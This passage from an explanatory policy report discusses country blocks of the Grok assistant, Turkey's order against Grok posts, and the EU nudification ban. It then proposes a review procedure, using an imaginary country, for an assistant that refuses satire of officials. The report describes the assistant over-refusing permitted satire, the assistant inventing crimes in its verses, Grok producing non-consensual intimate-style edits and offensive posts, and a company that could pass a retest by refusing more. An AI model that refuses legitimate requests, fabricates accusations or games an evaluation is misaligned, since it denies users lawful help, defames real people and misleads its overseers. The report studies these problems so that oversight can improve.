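xAI also promised to switch off image manipulation that could be used for deepfakes. The cybercrime agency described this more broadly, as an end to "any content manipulation", in Interaksyon's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026). Taken literally, that would also stop someone in Cebu from repairing a torn photograph of her grandfather.

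### Turkey and insults to national figures

On 9 July 2025 a court in Ankara blocked access to some of Grok's posts on X. The authorities accused Grok of insulting President Erdoğan, religious values and Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. Such insults can carry up to four years in prison, according to The Star's *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). Yaman Akdeniz, a Turkish expert on internet law, said the authorities had identified about 50 posts. Grok stayed available, but a minister said the government would ban it completely if necessary.

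Blocking 50 posts is a much lighter restriction than suspending an assistant, but Turkey's order is harder to justify. The Turkish government says the law protects the dignity of the president's office. Critics say the authorities often use it to stifle dissent. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) gives the example of an investigative journalist whom a court fined that month for posts it found insulting to the president. Al-Monitor's *In first AI crackdown, Turkey blocks access to some Grok content* (2025) reports that two months earlier X had blocked users in Turkey from seeing the account of Ekrem İmamoğlu, the jailed mayor of Istanbul and one of Erdoğan's main rivals. The Oversight Board considers laws against criticising the authorities incompatible with human rights law, so the norm behind the order is in dispute.

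Some of the 50 posts may have been simply abusive. Turkish media reported that Grok gave offensive answers to certain questions in Turkish, and in the same week it praised Hitler. xAI could reasonably decide that its assistant shouldn't abuse anybody, including a president. But a criminal law that singles out the president gives special protection to the person citizens most need to be able to criticise.

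An order against existing posts also doesn't affect Grok's next reply. To prevent a complete ban, xAI might have trained the model to avoid discussing Erdoğan, which would have affected users everywhere. There is no sign that it did, since Grok 4 Fast later refused none of the Oversight Board's requests for critical material, but X could still have a filter that works only in Turkey.

### The EU ban on "nudification"

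The European Union banned a function of AI systems in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which covers systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A second ban covers child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

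A company breaks the rules if it offers a system whose purpose is to make such material. It also breaks them if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical changes. A general assistant with good safeguards can therefore stay on the market with its image editor, but an app made only for undressing people can't.

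The ban doesn't cover cartoons, most medical images or virtual try-on software that keeps intimate parts covered. A business that makes furniture adverts using an image generator with poor safeguards doesn't break the ban, because use is prohibited only when someone deliberately makes prohibited material.

The ban also does not cover realistic images of partly undressed people if they show no intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. Many of the Grok images that caused the outrage showed women in bikinis, so some would probably fall outside the ban, although other laws on privacy or a person's image may apply. X's own measures in January covered bikinis.

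People may agree that exposing someone without consent is wrong but disagree about what counts as exposure. A woman in Aceh who always covers her hair might find a fabricated picture of her without a headscarf deeply humiliating. The EU ban wouldn't cover that picture, but Indonesia could reasonably ask a company to refuse such edits there. That would be a true local adaptation of a rule that most countries share.

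AlgorithmWatch (2026), a non-profit that studies automated systems, warned in April that a ban could go too far, especially for open-source software, which other people can alter. It argued that developers who take proper precautions shouldn't be liable when somebody misuses their system. The final text partly meets this concern by requiring only measures that are reasonable for the system and how the developer released it. A small developer may still struggle to know which measures are reasonable.

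Enforcement has started slowly. On the day the ban began to apply, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Together the ten sites had received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their annual turnover. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are keeping such tools from spreading.

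X changed Grok within days of the first blocks, but it had an otherwise lawful business to protect. A site that only undresses people in photos has little reason to add safeguards, since they would leave it with nothing to sell. Blocking such a site is easier to justify than blocking Grok, because users don't lose a tool they also need for things like translation or homework.

### When a restriction is better than adaptation

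A country has good reason to restrict an assistant instead of waiting for an adapted version when all of these conditions hold:

- The harm is serious, and it is either hard to undo or falls on people who never chose to use the assistant.
- The company has had a fair chance to fix the problem and hasn't, or the fix would take longer than people can safely wait.
- Restricting use in that country would reduce the harm.
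- The reason for the restriction passes the proportionality test in human rights law, which also means that nothing lighter would work.

The first blocks of Grok largely met these conditions. Women can't easily get such images back once they spread, and Malaysia had written to X twice. Switching off image editing would have been less restrictive, but only X and xAI could do that, and a government can usually only ask internet providers to block a service.

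The third condition was only partly met. The blocks made it harder for people in Malaysia to alter photographs, but did not stop people in other countries from altering photographs of Malaysian women. X's measure against generating bikini pictures has the same weakness, because it depends on where the user is, not where the woman lives. Changing the function worldwide protects people from cross-border harm much better than blocking the service in one country.

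The case for the blocks weakened after 14 January, because X had announced a fix. The remaining reason to keep them was to check that the fix worked. That was fair, since X's earlier limit on free users had left other routes open, but it justified the blocks only for as long as the checking took.

Turkey's order fails the fourth condition if the Oversight Board is right about such laws. Most everyday cultural mismatches fail the first condition. An assistant that recommends a clock as a gift for a grandmother in Taipei should be improved, but it would be absurd to switch it off for that mistake.

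Wrong legal advice is a harder case. A Mexican employee who gets Spain's rules on dismissal could miss a deadline and lose money she can't recover. The best fix is for the assistant to ask where she works. Until the company makes that change, it could stop the assistant from giving dismissal deadlines to users in Mexico and have it refer them to the labour authorities instead. For a few weeks, some users who would have got the right answer wouldn't get one, but they could still use the assistant for everything else.

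### A time limit and a test for lifting it

Indonesia and Malaysia called their blocks temporary, and Malaysia said its block would last until X had effective safeguards. Such an open-ended promise leaves a company that has fixed the problem dependent on officials' goodwill and allows new demands to be added. In the Philippines, a dispute about altered photographs of real people ended with a promise to exclude all pornography, whoever proposed it.

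A suspension should therefore end on a fixed date unless the authority publishes its reasons for extending it. Two or three weeks may be enough when the company only has to switch off a function. Retraining a model takes longer, but in the meantime the company could usually restore the assistant without the function that caused the harm.

When the authority imposes a restriction, it should publish the test for lifting it, and the test should cover only the behaviour that justified the restriction. The EU's wording is a useful starting point. Under it, the test is whether safeguards "reliably prevent" the prohibited material, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and whether the company corrects misuse that people observe or report. User reports belong in the test because they can catch what the safeguards miss.

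Testers independent of the company should try every version of the product available in the country, including the website and each app. They should write their requests in local languages and not show them to the company until the test is over. For tests that involve altering photographs, they can use pictures of adults who have agreed to take part.

Testing needs enough requests to detect rare failures. If 300 attempts produce no prohibited image, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a million attempts a month would produce 10,000 prohibited images. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure. These estimates assume that real users try the same things as the testers, but some users will be more persistent.

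The test should also include harmless requests, such as repairing an old family photograph or putting a shop's swimwear on a model who has agreed to it. Otherwise the company could pass by refusing everything, and people who had done nothing wrong would still be refused after the suspension ended.

A new version of the model can undo the fix, so testers should repeat the test whenever the company releases one. The authority should state in advance what result would bring back the restriction. Indonesia reserved the right to suspend Grok again for any violation, but a single bad image from a service with millions of users shouldn't be enough. A failure rate above the published limit would be a better trigger. The company should then have to switch off the function before the government blocks the whole assistant.

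## How would a review run from complaint to remedy?

Suppose that in Belmora, an imaginary country, 31 people complain that an assistant won't help them write comic verses about mayors and district governors. One governor complains that it sometimes does, and attaches a poem the assistant wrote that calls him a thief. Belmoran law punishes insulting a public official with up to two years in prison.

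The review body that receives the complaints is imaginary too. It can investigate and make recommendations, but it can't give the company orders. Its procedure adapts the published rules of the Oversight Board, which apply to posts on Meta's platforms.

### Deciding whether to take the case

Under the Oversight Board's bylaws, a user must first go through Meta's appeals process, then file within 15 days of Meta's final decision. Few assistants offer an appeal against a refusal, so the Belmora body only requires complainants to have reported the problem to the company. It sets no deadline, because the behaviour they are complaining about is still going on.

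The bylaws also exclude a case if the content is unlawful in a country connected with it and a ruling to allow it could expose Meta to criminal liability or government action. In Belmora, this rule would exclude the cases where the law restricts satire most. The body therefore hears such cases and considers the legal risk when it chooses a remedy.

Under the Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Review and Policy Guidance* (2024), staff make a longlist of cases, a committee cuts it to a shortlist, and Meta's lawyers remove any case the bylaws exclude. Staff keep count of these removals. A review body for AI assistants should publish its own count, since a company could use legal objections to avoid embarrassing cases.

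Belmora is small, and the Oversight Board's *Overarching Criteria for Case Selection* (2024) favour cases that affect many people. But they also call for geographic and linguistic diversity, and include cases about how a company's relations with governments influence its policies. The body accepts both complaints and joins them because they concern the same behaviour. The governor's position gives him no priority.

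Under the Board's rules, five members hear the case, at least one of them from Belmora's region. The rules give the Board up to 90 days to select a case, and it aims to decide within another 90, so a complaint could take six months.

### Finding out who holds each norm

The users say Belmorans have always mocked their officials. The governor says decent people don't insult those who serve them. Both claims are too vague to check, so the panel turns them into statements that could be false:

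- Most adults in Belmora find it acceptable to mock an official's public decisions in verse.
- Most adults in Belmora find it unacceptable to accuse an official of a crime without evidence.

The panel then invites comments. According to the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal*, the Board posts an anonymised summary of a case and gives people up to 14 days to submit comments of up to five pages. These limits suit a professional organisation better than a village poet, so the Belmora panel allows six weeks and accepts recorded speech in any local language.

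The people who comment are self-selected, so the panel also commissions an anonymous survey of 600 adults. Bagheri Nezhad recommends community validation and attention to variation within a language, so people from the coast and the highlands check the questions first. In the survey, 72 per cent accept verses about an official's decisions, but 19 per cent accept unproven accusations of crime. In the highlands, 48 per cent accept the verses. Both sides have described a real norm, though the users' norm is weaker in the highlands.

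The Board's rulebook also requires staff to assess what harm a decision could itself cause. In this case, publishing a complainant's verse could lead the police to its author, so the panel will describe the verses without quoting them.

### Reproducing the behaviour

Testers remove personal details from the complainants' requests and send each one ten times, both to the app and to the model without the app. The assistant refuses the request behind the governor's poem in three of the ten attempts.

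This kind of inconsistency is common. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, while varying the randomness of the replies. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of the requests got different decisions on different attempts, such as a refusal on one and full or partial help on another. In one model that Larsen examined more closely, decisions on requests for copyrighted text were especially unstable, perhaps because their harm is less clear. Satire of officials may be similarly borderline, so the users and the governor could both be describing the assistant accurately.

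Some of the apparent changes in Larsen's study came from the model that labelled the replies. The Belmora panel has two people label each reply independently.

### Comparing Belmora with other countries

The assistant might refuse to satirise any country's officials. To find out, testers write requests about Belmoran officials, then make copies that differ only in the names of the country and the official. Some copies name real democracies and others name an invented country, as in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

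Before starting, the testers publish their definition of a refusal and the smallest gap they would act on, 10 percentage points. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends registering such criteria in advance so that nobody can reinterpret the results.

The invented results use numbers from the Oversight Board's study of political criticism. The assistant refuses 34 per cent of the requests about Belmora and 14 per cent of those about other places, a gap of 20 points. Each percentage comes from 200 responses (40 prompts sent five times each), the same number the Board planned to collect for each model and group of countries.

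#### How uncertain is the gap?

A different set of prompts would have given a somewhat different gap. A 95 per cent confidence interval shows how much the gap could vary for this reason. If testers repeated the study many times with new prompts and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true gap.

The calculation starts with the standard error, which measures the typical size of the chance error. If all the responses were independent, it would be:

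√(0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 200 + 0.14 × 0.86 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.042, or 4.2 points

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is about 8 points, so it runs from 12 to 28.

But five replies to the same prompt are not independent. If the assistant refuses to write a limerick about the mayor once, it will probably refuse again. The correlation within each prompt measures this similarity from 0, where replies to one prompt are no more alike than replies to different prompts, to 1, where all five replies always get the same label. Suppose this correlation is 0.8.

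The design effect shows how much this correlation increases the variance, which is the square of the standard error:

1 + (5 − 1) × 0.8 = 4.2

The 200 responses contain as much information as about 48 independent ones (200 divided by the design effect of 4.2). The standard error is also 4.2 points, but this is a coincidence. The interval widens by a factor of about 2.05, the square root of the design effect, and now runs from about 3 to 37 points.

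The gap is still unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it could be well below the 10 points the testers said they would act on. If they had treated the responses as independent, they would have wrongly concluded that the gap was above 10.

#### How many different prompts does a reviewer need?

The table assumes the same refusal rates and a correlation of 0.8.

| Different prompts per group | Times each | Responses per group | Effective sample size | 95% interval for the gap |
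|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 48 | 3 to 37 points |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 50 | 4 to 36 points |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 111 | 9 to 31 points |
| 168 | 5 | 840 | 200 | 12 to 28 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 12 to 28 points |

Sending 200 different prompts once each takes no more responses than the original test and gives a much narrower interval, while sending the same 40 prompts a hundred times barely narrows it. Repeats are mainly useful for finding out how the assistant treats one particular request, such as the one behind the governor's poem.

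The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption, and real values vary. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven models repeatedly judge whether answers were correct. On their main set of questions, the correlation between judgments of the same answer ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. *Who Gets Named* (2026), an audit of the people that models name in their answers, found a correlation of only 0.258. With that value, the Belmora interval would run from about 8 to 32 points.

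Testers can avoid guessing the correlation by averaging the replies to each prompt and calculating the standard error from those averages, as Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Even a corrected interval can be too narrow, though, when there are few prompts. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups of related responses, which here means about 50 prompts.

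The testers should also vary the form, wording and subject of the prompts, for example by asking for a song about potholes or a sketch about a governor's new car. Kaur points out that prompts built from the same template tend to get similar responses, so forty limerick requests that differ only in the mayor's name could provide much less information than forty unrelated requests.

Matching the prompts also helps, because some requests are more likely to be refused whichever country they name, and comparing each request with its own copy removes that variation. If the two versions' refusal rates had a correlation of 0.4, the original interval of 3 to 37 points would narrow to about 7 to 33.

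The Belmora testers run a second round with 200 new requests and their matched copies, each sent once. The assistant refuses 68 of the requests about Belmora (34 per cent) and 28 of the copies (14 per cent), the same rates as before. Even without allowing for the matching, the interval for the difference now runs from 12 to 28 points. The whole interval is above 10, so the panel concludes that the assistant treats Belmora differently.

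### Looking for the cause

The app and the bare model refuse at about the same rate, whether the request comes from a Belmoran or a foreign network address. The cause is therefore unlikely to be the app's system prompt or a filter that works only in Belmora. The restriction is probably in the model itself or in a filter that the company applies to all its customers.

Liu and colleagues point out that a restriction in the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) is copied along with the model, while a filter stays with the company's service. If the company had published the weights, testers could run a copy on their own computers and see whether it still refused. It hasn't, so the panel needs the company's help.

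The panel asks for the company's internal records because even finding the restriction in the weights wouldn't show whether it came from an accidental habit, a company rule or a government request.

The company might refuse to share information. The Board's bylaws let Meta withhold information that it considers unnecessary for the decision, too difficult to provide, legally privileged or unsafe to share. If the company refuses the Belmora panel's request, the panel should report that it couldn't establish the cause and make a separate recommendation for each plausible cause.

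### Weighing the harm

Each refused user loses fairly little, since people can write their own verses. But the assistant has two million users in Belmora, and refusals affect professional satirists less than people who find writing hard. Refusals also affect Belmorans abroad, where the insult law doesn't apply.

Satire may hurt the governor's pride, but he is a public official with a press officer to answer for him. The panel still takes his complaint seriously and reads all 132 verses the assistant wrote about Belmoran officials in the second round. In 11 of them, the assistant accuses an official of a specific crime that no source has reported. These accusations could damage an innocent person's reputation and expose the user to a lawsuit. They also break a norm that most survey respondents share.

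The panel then applies the rights test to the two problems separately. An insult law that shields officials from ridicule would probably fail, given the Oversight Board's view of such laws. A narrow rule against attributing invented crimes to people would be much more likely to pass, because it protects reputations and leaves plenty of room for satire.

The panel recommends that the assistant stop inventing crimes, regardless of what caused the refusals. The assistant can still write a verse about a bribery case that newspapers have covered.

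### Matching the remedy to the cause

The governor wants the company to block the assistant in Belmora. That would take it away from two million people because of some bad verses, so the panel looks for a lighter remedy. The remedy that would work depends on why the assistant refuses.

| Cause of the refusals | Recommendation | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A habit from training | Retrain with examples of satire about officials in many countries, and meanwhile permit it in the system prompt | Days for the system prompt, months for retraining |
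| A company rule | Delete the rule, or limit it to invented crimes and threats, and apply it equally to every country | Days if the rule is in a filter, months if the company trained it into the model |
| A government request with no legal basis | Stop following it and publish it | The same as for a company rule |
| A law that binds the company | Restrict only what the law covers and only in Belmora, tell users, and challenge the law where possible | Weeks |

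If the cause is a habit, nobody at the company chose the refusals, so there is no rule to delete. A line in the system prompt may reduce them quickly, but only in the company's own app, so a newspaper that builds its own product on the model would need the retrained version. The company should also check that retraining hasn't made the assistant more willing to write threats.

If the cause is a company rule, the panel should ask what the rule was for. A rule written to prevent libel may need only narrower wording, but a rule that lists Belmora's officials by name needs a justification for treating them differently from other countries' officials.

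A government request is harder because the company may fear for its local staff. If an official only made a phone call, the restriction fails the rights test. If a court has made a binding order, the company can block the verses only in Belmora, as social media companies do with posts, so someone in Toronto could still get a verse about the governor. If the company had responded to the order by training the shared model to refuse, it would also have to undo that training.

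The Belmora body asks for a public response within 60 days, as the Board does with its recommendations. Meta has seven days to carry out the Board's ruling on a post, but it would make no sense to demand a retrained model that quickly.

### Where two reviewers would still disagree

Suppose the company's documents show that it wrote the rule to protect users from prosecution. One panel member thinks the assistant should mention the insult law and then write the verse, because adults can decide what risks to take in their own country. Another thinks a warning is not enough for a nineteen-year-old who has never dealt with the police. She would let the assistant write verses but not turn them into posters. They agree on the refusal rates, the survey and the law, but disagree about how far an assistant should protect people from their own government.

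They could also disagree about a law that Belmora's elected parliament passed after open debate and its courts upheld. One might accept narrow compliance inside the country, while the other might think a company shouldn't help enforce a law that fails the rights test, even if refusing means leaving Belmora.

More testing wouldn't settle either dispute. Under the Board's rules, a panel can decide by majority, nobody may abstain, and the written decision includes any dissent. The Belmora body does the same, so the company and the public can see which parts of the recommendation are based on evidence and which on a judgment about values.

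### Setting a date and a measure for retesting

The panel schedules a retest for 90 days after its decision, and another whenever the company releases a new model. If retraining will take longer than 90 days, the testers use the first retest to check the temporary instruction in the system prompt. They use 200 new requests with matched copies, and keep them secret until they finish.

To pass, the company must get the upper end of the 95 per cent interval for the gap below 10 points. Suppose it has fixed the problem completely, and the assistant now refuses 14 per cent of requests in both groups. With 200 different prompts sent once each, the interval would run from about −7 to 7 points, and the company would pass. With 40 prompts sent five times each and a correlation of 0.8, the interval would run from about −14 to 14 points, and the company would fail even though it had done everything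 the panel asked.

The company could also close the gap by refusing more requests about other countries. The panel therefore also requires the refusal rate for the matched copies to stay at or below 20 per cent. Testers will also read the new verses for invented crimes, since an assistant that refuses less often has more chances to write them.
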